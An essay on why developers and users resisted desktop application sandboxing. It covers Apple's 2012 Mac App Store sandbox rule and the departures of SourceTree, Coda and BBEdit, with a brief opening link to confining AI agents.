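# Why desktop application sandboxing met resistance from developers and users

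## What a desktop sandbox restricts and how a program gets access back

Desktop application sandboxing means running an ordinary program, such as a text editor or a music player, under limits that the operating system enforces, so that the program can reach only some of the files, devices and services its user can reach. iPhone apps have always run this way. From 2011 on, Apple, Microsoft and several Linux projects tried to put similar limits on desktop programs, which people had written, sold and used for decades without them. Many developers left the stores that required a sandbox, never adopted one, or asked for exceptions so wide that little confinement remained, and many users preferred the unconfined versions. The choice of whether to confine a program has now come up again for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using online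 accounts.

### Full user authority

Under the traditional desktop rule, called full user authority here, a program may do whatever the person who started it may do. A text editor on a home computer in 2010, for example, needed only a window to draw in, the keystrokes and clicks aimed at that window, the file being edited, and somewhere to keep its settings. But it could also read the user's saved mail, tax returns and browser history, and overwrite or delete every photograph. It could send copies of all this to a stranger over the network, usually without asking the user. It normally could not read the private files of other people with accounts on the same machine.

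The same problem applies to programs other than text editors. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) uses Solitaire as an example. The game needs only its window, the player's clicks and one file for the score, but it could also search the player's mail for something to sell or use the machine to forward spam.

The rule made sense when it began. In *Introducing App Sandbox*, a talk presenting Apple's new system to developers, Apple security engineer Ivan Krstić (2011) traced the rule to Unix in 1971, when people had to carry untrusted code to a computer on punch cards or magnetic tape. By 2011, people downloaded programs all the time and many machines had only one user, so separating users from each other gave little protection. But desktop software had developed under the old rule. A program could open any of its user's files, start other programs and read those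 programs' settings, and developers had built products that depended on this access.

### Honest programs and hostile ones

A desktop sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, that limits a program to fewer files, devices and services than its user can access. It can protect against two different dangers.

A legitimate program may contain a bug that an attacker can exploit. For example, when a user opens a doctored image in an image editor, the image can trigger an error in the decoding code that lets the attacker's instructions run with whatever access the editor has. Or the program's author may have written it to steal.

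Apple built its sandbox to limit the harm that bugs in honest programs can cause. *App Sandbox*, Apple's current documentation, says the purpose is to "contain damage if an app becomes compromised". Krstić told developers that the sandbox was not an antivirus system and did not try to stop software that started out as malware. A year later, in *The OS X App Sandbox*, Krstić (2012) assigned that job to Gatekeeper, a separate Mac feature meant to keep people from installing malicious programs by accident.

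Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019) found no official threat model from Apple, so in *State of the Sandbox* they pieced one together from its marketing, developer documentation and patents. They think Apple excludes hostile programs from this model because a sandbox cannot stop a program from abusing access it legitimately holds. For example, a malicious chat program with permission to read the user's contacts can upload them silently. The sandbox should still keep that program away from everything else. They also point out that once an attacker's code is running, it hardly matters whether it arrived through a bug or came with the program.

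How much a sandbox protects the user depends on what access the developer requests. In an Apple demonstration, Krstić sandboxed Adium, a chat program with about 75,000 lines of its own code. Before sandboxing, an attacker who broke into Adium could reach all the user's documents. Afterwards, the attacker could reach only the files the user had sent or received in that session, and needed another flaw, probably in the operating system itself, to reach the rest. This greatly reduced the attacker's access, but Krstić also gave Adium access to the address book and the network, which would let an intruder copy the user's contacts to another machine.

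### Permissions declared in advance

A sandboxed program is close to useless unless it gets some access back. According to *App Sandbox and the Mac App Store* (Krstić, 2011), a Mac program lost access to the network, the user's documents, the Open and Save dialogs, printing, the camera and the microphone when its developer turned the sandbox on. It kept a private folder, which Apple calls a container, for its own data.

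One way for a program to regain access is through a permission, a single named exception to the sandbox that the program declares or receives. Apple calls these permissions entitlements, and Microsoft calls them capabilities in AppContainer, the sandbox introduced with Windows 8. On a Mac, the developer lists the program's entitlements before release and seals the list into the program with a digital signature. The system checks requests against this list while the program runs.

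Permissions differ in how much they allow. Apple's list ranges from fine permissions, such as read-only access to files the user selects, to coarse ones that cover a whole class of resources, such as the entire Pictures or Downloads folder. The broadest file permission is named "files.all". Network access in the 2011 version was also coarse. Krstić explained that outgoing connections were either on or off. A developer could not limit a program to particular addresses, so a weather program that needed one server could connect to any address on the internet.

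The coarseness was partly deliberate. Apple launched the sandbox with fewer than 15 permissions, by Krstić's count, and wanted each to be simple enough for an ordinary user to understand. Krstić contrasted this with Android's hundreds. By 2019 the Mac had roughly 50 documented permissions, according to Blochberger and colleagues, who still called the system easy to use but rather inflexible. A longer list could match each program's needs more closely, but it would give developers more work and leave more to review and get wrong.

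A program's permissions also accumulate. The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes*, an explainer on a site about Macs, gives the example of an image editor. The editor gets permission to open and save the files its user picks, then to access the Pictures folder, then to use the camera. Each request is reasonable, but each permission weakens the sandbox. Some sandboxed programs have so many permissions that they seem free to do almost anything.

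Even if every developer asked for as little access as possible, a list fixed before the program runs could not include every file a user will later want to open. A text editor may have to open a letter in the Documents folder today and a list on a memory stick tomorrow. Its developer can request access to every file, which removes most of the protection, or request none, which leaves the editor unable to open the user's files. Miller and colleagues saw this as the central flaw of sandboxes with fixed rules, because what a program needs changes as it runs. Access could be added while the program was running, but only through what they called "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes".

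### The powerbox

How much access a program needs depends heavily on how the user specifies which files to use. Two Unix commands that can both copy a file show the difference. With `cp`, the user types two file names, which `cp` receives as text. It must then find and open the files itself, so it needs the authority to open any file a user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the typed command) opens both files and passes them to `cat` already open, so `cat` needs no other access to the disk. In practice, Unix ran both commands with the user's full authority.

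A powerbox applies this to the file dialog. It is a dialog that the system runs on the program's behalf, in which the user's choice of a file is itself the grant of access to that file. On a Mac, as Krstić described it, opening one document goes like this:

1. The user chooses Open, and the program asks the system for a file dialog. It cannot make a working one itself, because the sandbox would block it from looking inside the Documents folder.
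2. A separate system process, which runs outside the sandbox, draws the dialog. To the user it looks just like the one the program used to draw.
3. The user picks a file. The choice has to come from the user, so Apple bars sandboxed programs from faking clicks and keystrokes. Otherwise a hijacked program could open the dialog and help itself.
4. The system widens the program's sandbox to cover that file, where it lies on the disk, and nothing else in the folder.

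By default, a program's access to a file or folder the user has chosen ends when the program quits. A program can save its permission for files or folders it will need again, which is how Apple's Mail keeps access to the folder its user chose for downloads. Dragging a document onto a program or picking it from the menu of recent items also gives the program access to it.

This approach is attractive because the user answers no security question and only picks a file, which they were going to do anyway. Apple did not invent the idea. *Announce* (2005), a message to a mailing list of the Linux desktop project GNOME, introduced a working powerbox for Gtk, the toolkit many Linux programs use for their windows and dialogs. Flatpak, a later packaging system for Linux, offers the same thing as one of its "portals".

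### The document-editor assumption

All of this assumes that a user opens one document by hand, works on it and saves it. This document-editor assumption fits a word processor or a simple image editor well, but much desktop software works differently.

Sandboxing can break even a program that opens only the files its user picks. Many editors save by writing the new version to a temporary file beside the original and then swapping the two, so that a crash partway through doesn't destroy the document. Krstić warned that developers' own code for this would fail under Apple's sandbox, because the user had picked the document but not the temporary file. Apple had a replacement, but these developers had to find it and switch to it.

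A sandboxed program may also be unable to open related files that the user didn't select. A movie player can open the film the user selected but not the subtitles in the same folder. Similarly, opening a document doesn't give the program access to a large video it refers to in another location. Apple fixed both problems within a year by letting developers declare that certain file types go together and letting documents store access permissions for the files they refer to. These fixes suggest that some early complaints were about an unfinished design more than sandboxing itself.

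Restoring access is harder for a program that searches all the user's folders, because it has no particular file to ask for. A sandboxed Mac program that queried Spotlight, the system's search index, got results only from its own container. Restoring access is harder still for a program that runs other programs. A tool that a sandboxed program launches directly inherits the same sandbox, so a compiler started from a code editor cannot read source files that the user never gave the editor access to. Similarly, a plug-in is bound by the limits of the program that loads it, but that program's developer could not have listed in advance what the plug-in would need.

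The sandbox also restricts programs whose purpose is to act on other programs. Macs have long let one program control another by sending it messages called Apple events. Krstić explained that a program free to send them is not really in a sandbox, because it can have the file manager fetch files for it or have Terminal, the command-line window, run anything. Apple partly solved this by letting programs make some of their commands available to sandboxed programs. A mail program, for example, could let them compose a message but not send it. Scripts that users attach to a program themselves run outside the sandbox, from a folder that the program can read but not write to. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* still forbids reading or changing other programs' preferences, closing other programs and configuring the network, so a better file dialog would not help a utility whose main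 function is one of these.

### Who pays and who benefits

Three parties have a stake in desktop sandboxing, and they want different things. The platform owner (Apple, Microsoft, or the people who run a Linux project) wants to prevent any careless program, whoever wrote it, from causing users serious problems. The owner designs the sandbox, but other developers have to adapt their programs to it.

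Developers have to do the work of sandboxing their programs. For a simple program, this may only involve ticking some boxes. Krstić acknowledged that other developers would have to break their programs into separate pieces with separate permissions. Everyone submitting to Apple's store would also have to explain why each permission was necessary. In return, developers get protection against an attack that may never come. Krstić reported that they often asked why anyone would bother to attack a small app. His answer was that most of the code running inside a small app was written by somebody else, and that showing a single web page brings in millions of lines of such code. This is a good answer, but it doesn't make up for weeks of work.

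Users want their files safe, but they choose a program for what it does. The developer of Neu, a small Mac utility for creating new files, expected a sandbox to force it to ask where to save every time. In Elegant Chaos' *Sandboxing and Neu* (2011), the developer called sandboxing a great idea but predicted that the compulsory save prompt would annoy people who had turned that prompt off. People who automated their Macs had their own reasons to worry. In *The App Store, sandboxing, and AppleScript* (2011), the blogger Dr. Drang admitted to getting "a little nervous" on reading about the coming rules.

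Developers and users notice the sandbox's drawbacks in daily work, when a feature disappears or a new dialog appears, but the benefit shows only when an attack fails. Krstić liked to compare the sandbox to a seatbelt, though a sandbox is harder to see. Blochberger and colleagues found that the only easy way for a Mac user to tell whether a program runs in a sandbox was to check a column that Apple hides by default in Activity Monitor, the system's list of running programs.

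## The 2012 Mac App Store rule and why SourceTree left

Apple opened the Mac App Store in January 2011, and that June it told developers that every program they submitted would soon have to run in a sandbox. The rule covered only the store. Developers could still choose direct distribution, offering a program from their own site, and that program could keep full user authority. So each developer in the store had to decide whether being there was worth losing the features the sandbox would take away.

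### From an optional sandbox to a condition of sale

The Mac gained a sandbox in 2007 with Mac OS X 10.5, but a program had to confine itself by calling a system function, so only developers who wanted a sandbox used one. Mac OS X 10.7 (Lion), released in July 2011, introduced the App Sandbox, which depends on the program's digital signature instead. As Levin (2016) noted in *The Apple Sandbox*, this let Apple, rather than the developer, enforce the sandbox. Apple could check the signature on each submission to the store and reject any program that had not enabled the sandbox.

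Apple postponed its sandboxing deadline twice. In June 2011 Krstić announced that the rule would start in November, but that month Apple moved the date to 1 March 2012. According to *Apple's March 2012 sandbox rule angers developers* (2011), developers would have had to sandbox updates to their existing programs as well as new programs. On 21 February, nine days before the new deadline, Apple postponed it again, to 1 June. In a statement MacRumors quoted in *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps*, Apple said developers needed time to use new permissions and programming interfaces it had just released. Earlier that month, a developer had warned MacRumors that enforcing the rule in March would cause major problems because the sandbox still had bugs.

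Apple also softened the rule. It promised in its *FAQs on App Sandboxing* (2012) that unsandboxed programs already in the store could stay and still receive bug fixes. New programs had to use the sandbox from 1 June, and so did older ones if their developers wanted to add features.

Two other decisions by Apple affected developers' choices, one by pushing them to accept the sandbox and the other by making it easier to avoid. Apple limited iCloud, its service for syncing data between devices, to programs from the store. As iClarified's *Mac App Store Sandbox Leaves Developers Frustrated* (2012) explained, developers who wanted iCloud therefore had to accept the sandbox. But in February 2012 Apple announced Gatekeeper, which by default would let Macs run programs from outside the store if a developer registered with Apple had signed them. The developer of Clipstart, who had worried about whether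 future Macs would run such programs at all, wrote in *sandboxing and clipstart* (2012) that Gatekeeper "at least gives me a way out", and took Clipstart out of the store.

### How the rule worked

The permission `com.apple.security.app-sandbox` switches the sandbox on. According to Apple's *Enabling App Sandbox*, the other sandbox permissions have no effect without it. When the user opens the program, system code reads the permissions from its signature and applies the sandbox very early in the launch. From then on, the kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces it, and a forbidden request fails with an error. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), a technical overview, adds that a program cannot turn the sandbox off once it is on.

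A Mac user's home folder holds their documents and also settings that many programs read and write. When a sandboxed program looks up the home folder, the system returns the location of the program's own private container instead. Krstić explained that Apple did this by setting two variables that make its programming libraries treat the container as home, rather than through elaborate file redirection. If the program finds the real home folder another way, the kernel blocks access. This works well for a program that uses only its own settings, but it caused SourceTree a good deal of trouble.

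Apple's reviewers then looked at the permissions. Krstić told developers that each one had to match a feature users could see. His running example was an imaginary program for watching grass grow, whose developer would have a hard time justifying access to the address book.

Apple offered temporary exceptions for programs that could not yet work under these limits. Each exception reopened part of the sandbox, subject to review. A developer could list folders the program needed or name other programs it had to control. *App Sandbox Temporary Exception Entitlements* describes a format that can limit an exception to read-only access to a single folder. But developers could also use it to request much broader access, so a lot depended on the reviewer.

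The most important late addition was the security-scoped bookmark, which lets a program regain access to the user's chosen files after a restart. The program requests and stores a sealed piece of data that represents one file or folder. Later it returns the data to the system, which checks the seal and restores access. The bookmark works only for the program and user that created it. The program must also report to the system when it starts and stops using the file. Krstić warned that if a program repeatedly failed to report that it had stopped, the kernel would eventually deny it access to any new files.

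Bookmarks arrived in OS X 10.7.3, and Apple's *Document Revision History* (2017) dates their documentation to 16 February 2012, two weeks before the March deadline. Developers with customers on 10.7.0 to 10.7.2 still had a problem because, as *Sandbox Deadline* (2012) pointed out, those versions lacked bookmarks.

### What SourceTree's users would have lost

SourceTree is a program for working with Git and Mercurial, which programmers use to record every change to their code. Each project is stored with its history in a folder called a repository. In February 2012, before Apple announced the second delay, SourceTree's developer, Steve Streeting, published a long post on the site of SourceTree's owner, Atlassian, explaining why the store would stop receiving updates to the program (Atlassian, 2012). He had been filing bug reports about the sandbox since mid-2011 and had received only a form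 reply to most of them.

He complained mainly that Apple had designed the sandbox for simple document editors. SourceTree watched many folders at once and worked alongside other tools.

The sandbox would first have affected typed file paths. A user copying a repository from a server could paste in its web address, and SourceTree would suggest a destination, using the user's normal projects folder and the last part of the address. Often the user just pressed OK. In the sandbox, a typed or suggested path gives a program no access, because the user has to choose the location in the system's own dialog. This protects users, since an intruder who has taken over a program can supply a path as easily as they can, but it would have added a step to something people did constantly. Bookmarks offered a partial fix. Choosing a folder gives a program access to everything inside it, according to Apple's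 *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, so a user could have picked the projects folder once and let SourceTree suggest locations within it. The user would still have needed the dialog to choose a location anywhere else.

Losing access on restart was much worse. SourceTree's main window listed all of a user's repositories and showed the state of each. Streeting expected the sandbox to block about 90% of them after a restart, which would have made the list "completely useless". The sandbox drops access by default so that a program does not gradually build up access to everything its user has ever opened, which an attacker who broke into the program could then exploit. This is the only obstacle that Apple properly fixed. Bookmarks let an app keep its access after a restart, though it must first ask the user once for each repository or for a folder that contains them. Streeting added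 a note about bookmarks to his post almost as soon as he published it, and remarked that Apple was "cutting it fine".

SourceTree also relied on settings that users had already made for other tools. Programmers usually connect to code servers over SSH, a secure login system, and keep their SSH keys in the home folder. SourceTree found those keys automatically, along with the user's Git and Mercurial settings. Inside a container it would have found none of them. This restriction protected valuable data, because a stolen SSH key can let an intruder into an employer's servers. But users would have had to import their keys and settings by hand, and do so again whenever they changed them.

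Apple provided a way to bring old settings into the container, but it could only move files, not copy them. When Streeting tried it on the SSH files, SourceTree worked, but the originals were gone from the home folder, where every other tool looked for them. With the bookmarks Apple added later, SourceTree could have asked the user for access to those folders once and kept it. It would still have needed a temporary exception to find the settings without asking, as it had before.

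SourceTree also had a button that opened Terminal in the right project folder by sending an Apple event. The sandbox blocks such events so that a program cannot escape it by sending commands to Terminal. Streeting suggested that the system ask the user's permission, as it already did when a program wanted a stored password. Apple closed the request as a known issue. That summer, Apple began letting programs make selected commands available to sandboxed programs, and Krstić said that it had already done this for a few of its own, including Mail and iTunes. For programs that have not made any commands available, Apple still refers developers to the temporary exception in its documentation.

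The sandbox also prevented SourceTree from choosing which program opened a file, so it could only use the default. SourceTree had opened Git's settings files in TextEdit because the default on many users' Macs was something unsuitable, such as Terminal. Streeting did not say what the restriction was for. It was probably meant to stop a hijacked program from writing a harmful script and then picking a program that would run it outside the sandbox. None of the four additions that Krstić presented in June 2012 dealt with this restriction.

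Finally, the first launch of a sandboxed SourceTree would have moved the user's preferences into the program's container and deleted them from their old location. Containers stop other sandboxed programs from reading a program's data, but the move would have kept users from going back to an older version with their settings intact. It would also have kept them from switching freely between the store version and the one on Atlassian's site, as some did to try a beta or get an urgent fix. Apple later let programs from the same developer share a folder, which could have helped with the switching. Streeting did not think either problem was very serious.

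Apple had fixed another bug by the time he wrote. The sandbox used to stop SourceTree from ending processes it had started, so a download would have kept running after the user cancelled it.

### Rivals outside the store

Streeting could have kept more of these features by asking for temporary exceptions. Developers had more or less agreed, he wrote, that a program with the restart problem should request access to every file. That would have removed most of the protection for the user's documents while leaving SourceTree with all the other restrictions. He also expected arguments with reviewers, who would reconsider the exceptions with each update. He had already appealed several times when a reviewer objected to something Apple had approved before, and had won every time.

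Streeting also worried that the exceptions were "temporary". Apple had said it would withdraw them at some point, and he did not want to build on something that might disappear. Krstić tried to address this concern in June 2012, explaining that the name meant only that Apple did not yet have a safe permanent method. Apple was still adding temporary exceptions to its documentation in March 2017, so Streeting was probably too pessimistic about how long they would last, though he had little to go on in early 2012.

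The strongest argument in Streeting's post is about competition. Other Git programs outside the store would still pick up the user's settings automatically. Streeting wrote that if a user asked why SourceTree didn't, he would have "no good answer" except that Apple had made him do it. If Apple had sandboxed every Mac program, SourceTree's rivals would have had the same awkward dialogs and missing keys. Because the rule applied only in the store, a developer who obeyed it gave competitors an advantage that users could see every day. In return, SourceTree's users would have had some protection against an attack that most of them would never experience.

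"Fundamentally, sandboxing is a good idea," Streeting wrote, and he approved of making programs state what they need. He also said the store had been worth its inconveniences as long as they fell on developers. But he refused to publish a version that he considered a downgrade for users.

SourceTree's departure was less straightforward than his announcement suggested. The store received version 1.4.4 in June 2012, after the rule had taken effect. Kothuri (2012) asked about newer versions in *Will SourceTree updates be available on the apple mac app store?*, and version 1.5.3 then appeared there in August. Streeting replied that the team had submitted it "just to see if it would get through" and was surprised when it did. In January 2013, a member of the SourceTree team said that Apple had now stopped accepting updates because of the sandbox rule. This was a reply to Golebiowski (2013), who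 had noticed in *Mac App Store version is outdated* that a fix for a bug found only in the store version was available only from the website.

The old version stayed on sale in the store. Six months later, Ramirez (2013) asked in *mas vs site build* which version to use, and was told that the store's copy was much older and lacked the website copy's stability improvements. A rule meant to make software safer had left some users with an outdated, unsandboxed program.

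### Programs that adapted, froze or left

Many developers had a much easier time. In The Verge's *Sandbox of frustration*, from July 2012, the developer of the Twitter program Tweetbot described the work as "clicking a bunch of checkboxes". The maker of DoOneThing, a very simple program, said much the same. But the developers of Day One, a diary program, lost several weeks and had to offer its command-line tool as a separate download from their own site.

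Some fears also proved exaggerated. Gus Mueller, who makes the image editor Acorn, had expected to lose plug-ins and screenshots, but he told Macworld, in an article carried by MacSurfer (2012), that both still worked. Acorn lost only a small shortcut for changing an image's format by typing a different file extension.

The programs in serious trouble were mostly utilities that act on other programs. The company Many Tricks sold three of these, Moom, Witch and Time Sink, which relied on the Mac's accessibility functions to operate other programs' windows and controls. Apple offered no sandbox permission for this, so Many Tricks planned to sell major new versions only from its own site. The encryption program Espionage ran into a smaller obstacle with the same result, because it needed a standard Mac command for handling disk images that did not work in the sandbox.

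Permission to publish bug fixes was of limited use to programs like these. In *Mac App Store Failure*, Tao Effect, the maker of Espionage, called unsandboxed programs "dead in the store" because customers expect new features. The company withdrew Espionage and asked everyone who had bought it there to find a receipt file inside the program, upload it and wait for a new licence by email.

The unevenness that Streeting described between the store and the web also existed within the store, because the allowance favoured older programs over new ones. In *Mac App Store submission rejected for missing sandbox*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the maker of a new window manager complained that Apple's automatic check had rejected it, while an older window manager without a sandbox stayed on sale and kept getting updates. An Apple engineer replied that he could not speak for the review team, but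 that sandboxed programs cannot use the accessibility functions a window manager needs.

### Jalkut's proposal to widen the permissions

Daniel Jalkut, who made the blogging program MarsEdit, thought Apple should keep the sandbox and finish building it. In Red Sweater's *Fix The Sandbox* (2012), published the day after Apple documented its bookmarks, he compared a program to a stranger at the door. Gatekeeper checks who the stranger is, and the sandbox checks what they plan to do. If Apple's list of permitted activities doesn't include fixing pipes, an honest plumber has to give some other reason for visiting and then isn't allowed to fix them.

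Jalkut proposed using the programs already in the store to decide which permissions to add to the list. Apple's reviewers had approved these programs and customers had bought them, so if one did something reasonable that the sandbox prevented, Apple should treat this as a bug in the sandbox and add a permission. Once the list was long enough, developers outside the store would have little reason to avoid the sandbox either. Apple could then show users what each program was entitled to do, and let experts change the settings one by one.

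The enforcement system could have supported much of this. In a later Red Sweater post, Jalkut examined the files Apple uses to define its sandboxes and found that they could express far finer rules than the permissions Apple offered developers. *Sandboxing on macOS* describes large programs outside the store that use such custom rules because the App Sandbox is too inflexible for them.

Jalkut's readers raised a harder problem. One expected most people to click OK on anything. Another, Travis Butler, pointed to Path, a social network program. Access to the address book and access to the internet each sound reasonable for such a program, but together they let it upload all the user's contacts. A longer list of permissions would make combinations like this harder to spot.

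Adding permissions to a list also has limits, because some of the behaviour that customers had happily paid for, such as controlling Terminal, amounts to full user authority. Apple could add a permission for it, but the sandbox would then barely restrict any program that held that permission. Jalkut's test works well for needs that Apple had overlooked, like remembering a folder, but badly for programs whose whole purpose is to control other programs. Apple's additions in 2012 roughly followed this division. It added bookmarks and a limited form of scripting, but never gave window managers the access they needed.

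### Arment's argument about buyers

Marco Arment, the developer of the reading program Instapaper, wrote about the rule as a customer in *The Mac App Store’s future of irrelevance* in July 2012. He had liked the store so much in its first year that he bought everything he could there, even when the store's version cost more or he had already paid for the program elsewhere. Now programs he had bought were leaving the store, and he could no longer count on getting updates. He said he would probably buy directly from the developer the next time he had a choice.

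Arment expected other customers to reach the same conclusion after losing a program. With fewer buyers, fewer developers could afford to sell only through the store, and fewer would build on iCloud. He argued that Apple was used to telling developers to comply or leave, but that on the Mac leaving was often the better choice. He warned that the store could become an "irrelevant, low-traffic flea market".

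Postbox, an email program that had just left the store, prompted Arment's post but was a poor example. Arment inferred that sandboxing had finally made it leave, but its founder, Sherman Dickman, gave The Verge reasons unrelated to sandboxing. The store offered no free trials, upgrade discounts or volume licences, and it did not tell developers who their customers were. Dickman had also had to remove features such as add-ons to meet the store's general guidelines. *Postbox and the Mac App Store* (2012) quotes him as saying that the store was not changing quickly enough to fit Postbox's existing sales policies.

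Readers raised a different objection to Arment's argument, that only geeks would care. He answered the same day in *It's not just the geeks like us*. He wrote that he had predicted only that people who had lost a program would stop trusting the store for serious software, not that most users or most developers would abandon it. Ordinary people used serious software too, he argued, and most Mac users already depended on something the store didn't have, such as Microsoft Office or Adobe's programs.

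This answers the point about geeks, but it weakens the case against the sandbox, because the sandbox worsened gaps that already existed in the store. Office and Adobe's programs were missing before the rule took effect, and so was the backup program SuperDuper, another of Arment's examples. Arment had noted, when he recommended Jalkut's proposal in *Fix The Sandbox*, that the store's earlier rules already kept SuperDuper out.

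### Complaints that had nothing to do with the sandbox

Developers who left the store often gave several reasons, some of which would have applied even without the sandbox.

Paid upgrades are the clearest example. Mac developers traditionally charged existing customers a reduced price for a major new version, but the store had no way to do this. When Apple updated its own database program, Bento, it removed the old version and sold the new one as a separate purchase. *Apple's Vision for Paid Upgrades* (2012), also on Arment's site, pointed out that this was unfair to anyone who had just bought the old version, and that its users could no longer get bug fixes. Nisus, which makes the word processor Nisus Writer, was still telling customers in *Upgrades And The Mac App Store* (2021) that they had to buy directly to get an upgrade discount. Nisus also earned more from direct sales. Apple's standard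 commission was 30%, whether or not a program was sandboxed.

Waiting for Apple's reviewers was a separate annoyance, but the sandbox added to it by giving them more to question. When the design program Sketch left the Mac App Store in December 2015, its developer gave slow reviews, sandboxing and the lack of upgrade pricing as reasons, according to MacRumors' *Popular Design App 'Sketch' Leaves Mac App Store* (2015). That list doesn't show how much the sandbox mattered.

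SourceTree is better evidence because Atlassian gave its updates away, so upgrade prices and Apple's commission can hardly explain its decision to leave the store. Streeting had also said that the store's other inconveniences were worth putting up with.

### What became of the forecast

Arment was right that the store would not become the only place to get Mac software. Apple still lets developers distribute programs themselves, and still requires the App Sandbox only in the store. Sourcetree, as Atlassian now spells it, remains outside the store. Desktop Insights' analysis of the current version lists a single permission, for sending Apple events.

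His worry about iCloud faded because Apple changed the terms. By the time Sketch was helping its customers move, it could tell them in *leaving the mac app store* that iCloud Drive worked with programs from any source. That removed one of the main reasons to accept the sandbox, but it also meant iCloud no longer depended on the store's success.

The effect on buyers' trust is less clear. Several customers who commented on Espionage's departure were delighted and hoped that old features would return. One was "deeply disappointed", partly because he had assumed that a program from the store would be sandboxed. A few comments on a developer's blog can't show what most buyers thought, but they suggest that some people valued the protection and didn't know whether they were getting it.

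The Mac App Store did not become the flea market that had been predicted. Panic and Bare Bones, two well-known Mac developers, had programs back in the store by 2019. PopClip, a utility that acts on text the user selects in other programs, cannot work in a sandbox, yet it stayed in the store for almost twelve years after the rule took effect. Its developer submitted updates as bug fixes and gradually slipped in new features. In March 2024 a reviewer objected, and the developer withdrew PopClip rather than stop improving it. He could leave because by then he had his own shop and a steady income from a subscription service. He still expected to lose sales overall, because many of his customers preferred to buy from the store.

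## Coda's departure in 2014 and BBEdit's return in 2019

In 2014 Panic withdrew Coda, a program for building websites, from the Mac App Store and kept it out. Bare Bones Software withdrew BBEdit, a text and code editor, the same year, but brought it back in April 2019 as a sandboxed program that asks the user for access to the whole disk.

### Panic's attempt to sandbox Coda

Panic spent years trying to make Coda work in the sandbox. In 2012 Cabel Sasser, one of the company's founders, published a list of the changes it would need, and Panic kept finding more problems while it worked on version 2.5. In Panic's *Coda 2.5 and the Mac App Store* (2014), Sasser called the program "something of a sandboxing worst-case scenario". He credited Apple's staff with suggesting workarounds and temporary exceptions and helping Panic get very close. But by May 2014 the rest of Coda 2.5 was nearly finished,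 customers were waiting, and Panic had "run out of time". Panic decided to release it without a sandbox, which ruled out the Mac App Store, although Apple had not rejected the program.

Coda had a built-in command line, could connect to a MySQL database on the user's own Mac, and could edit files as root, the administrator account that can change almost anything on the machine. Panic would have had to cut all of these and more, according to Sasser in *The 2014 Panic Report*. Such features are hard to fit into any sandbox. A command line loses most of its usefulness if Coda's sandbox also restricts its commands. Editing as root changes files that even the user's own account cannot, though web programmers have ordinary reasons to do it, such as changing a web server's settings.

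Michael Tsai, a Mac developer, was less forgiving than Sasser in *Coda 2.5 Not Sandboxable, Leaves Mac App Store* (2014). He pointed out that Apple still hadn't documented which of its programming interfaces worked in the sandbox. Panic had failed despite having excellent engineers and special help from Apple, so Tsai wondered how many hours other developers had wasted.

Leaving the store also meant losing iCloud, which Apple then reserved for programs distributed there. Coda's users relied on it to sync their lists of websites across devices. Panic spent many months building a free replacement, Panic Sync, which was syncing more than 400,000 sites by the end of 2014. The sandbox was probably not the only reason, since Sasser also wanted control of both the program and the server. When Panic later put another program in the store, it still didn't use iCloud, because it could investigate syncing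 problems directly in its own service.

Panic made the move easy for customers by having Coda 2.5 unlock for free if it found a copy from the store on their Mac. Customers lost the store's simple way of installing programs on a new computer, but they got bug fixes sooner because Panic could now publish a fix within minutes of finishing its tests. Sasser described "an incredible, almost indescribable sense of relief".

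### Coda's sales after it left

Sasser had been nervous about leaving the Mac App Store, so he checked what happened to sales. Coda left in mid-October 2014, when version 2.5 came out. New versions bring a short burst of sales, so he compared September with November. Panic sold a couple of hundred fewer copies in November, but its revenue from Coda rose by about 44%.

Panic no longer paid Apple's 30% commission and had also raised the price from $79, a sale price, to the usual $99. Sasser thought that even without these changes, revenue would not have fallen as much as he had feared.

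This is weak evidence about how leaving the store affects sales. It covers only one month on each side, and a much-improved version may still have been attracting buyers in November. Sasser also didn't publish total sales, so "a couple of hundred" could be a small share or a large one. His revenue figure does limit how far sales could have fallen. If Panic sold every September copy through the store at $79 and kept $55.30 of each sale, it needed to sell about 80% as many copies in November, at $99 each, to earn 44% more. So unit sales fell by at most about 20%, and by less if Panic sold some of September's copies directly.

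A developer can calculate in advance how many sales they can lose by leaving the store and still break even. At equal prices, a $100 program earns its developer $70 in the store and $100 outside it, so 70 direct sales bring in as much as 100 store sales, and the break-even loss is 30%. Panic could lose more of Coda's sales because each copy earned $55.30 in the store and $99 outside. About 56 direct sales brought in as much as 100 store sales, so the break-even loss was about 44%. Panic's revenue also rose by 44%, but this is a coincidence.

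These calculations leave out payment fees, which would lower the break-even figures slightly, and the cost of running something like Panic Sync. Some of the lost buyers would leave because of the higher price, wherever the program was sold. But the store still had to bring in many extra customers to justify its commission, even without counting any features lost to the sandbox.

Panic could expect many of its customers to follow it. Sasser admitted that "we have it easy" with an established program and a dedicated following, and said leaving would have been much harder for an unknown company. Kevin Walzer, a small developer, had already found leaving hard. Apple's reviewers rejected his programs three times, partly because of the sandbox permissions he requested, and he left the store in September 2012. By November he was having second thoughts, and Tsai quotes him as saying the store brought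 in sales he could not get elsewhere.

For some established programs, the store mattered much less. In 2022, fewer than 10% of users of Kaleidoscope, a file-comparison program, had the store version. Its developers still spent almost a month making its command-line tool work in the sandbox, according to a post by one of them quoted in Tsai's *Mac App Store and Investing Engineering Time*. He said the work did not improve security, because the tool already had the same limits as any sandboxed program that started it.

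### Why BBEdit left

BBEdit had been one of the first programs in the store in 2011. Rich Siegel, the founder of Bare Bones, announced its departure at a conference in Montreal in October 2014. According to *BBEdit at Max Q* (Snell, 2014), Siegel listed the store's problems and said of each one that it was not the reason. They included Apple's commission, the lack of any information about customers, and an update that had crashed Apple's submission tool. Another was the store's guidelines, including the sandbox, which had forced Bare Bones to move some features into separate downloads. Siegel left because of all these problems together, and because many of them struck just as he was trying to release a new version. BBEdit's departure is therefore weaker evidence of opposition to the sandbox than Coda's.

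Apple was also a competitor, and it did not always follow its own rule. *BBEdit Leaving the Mac App Store* (Tsai, 2014) quotes the blogger John Gruber, who thought people had paid too little attention to the sandbox exemption for Apple's own programs in the store.

### What Apple changed in 2018

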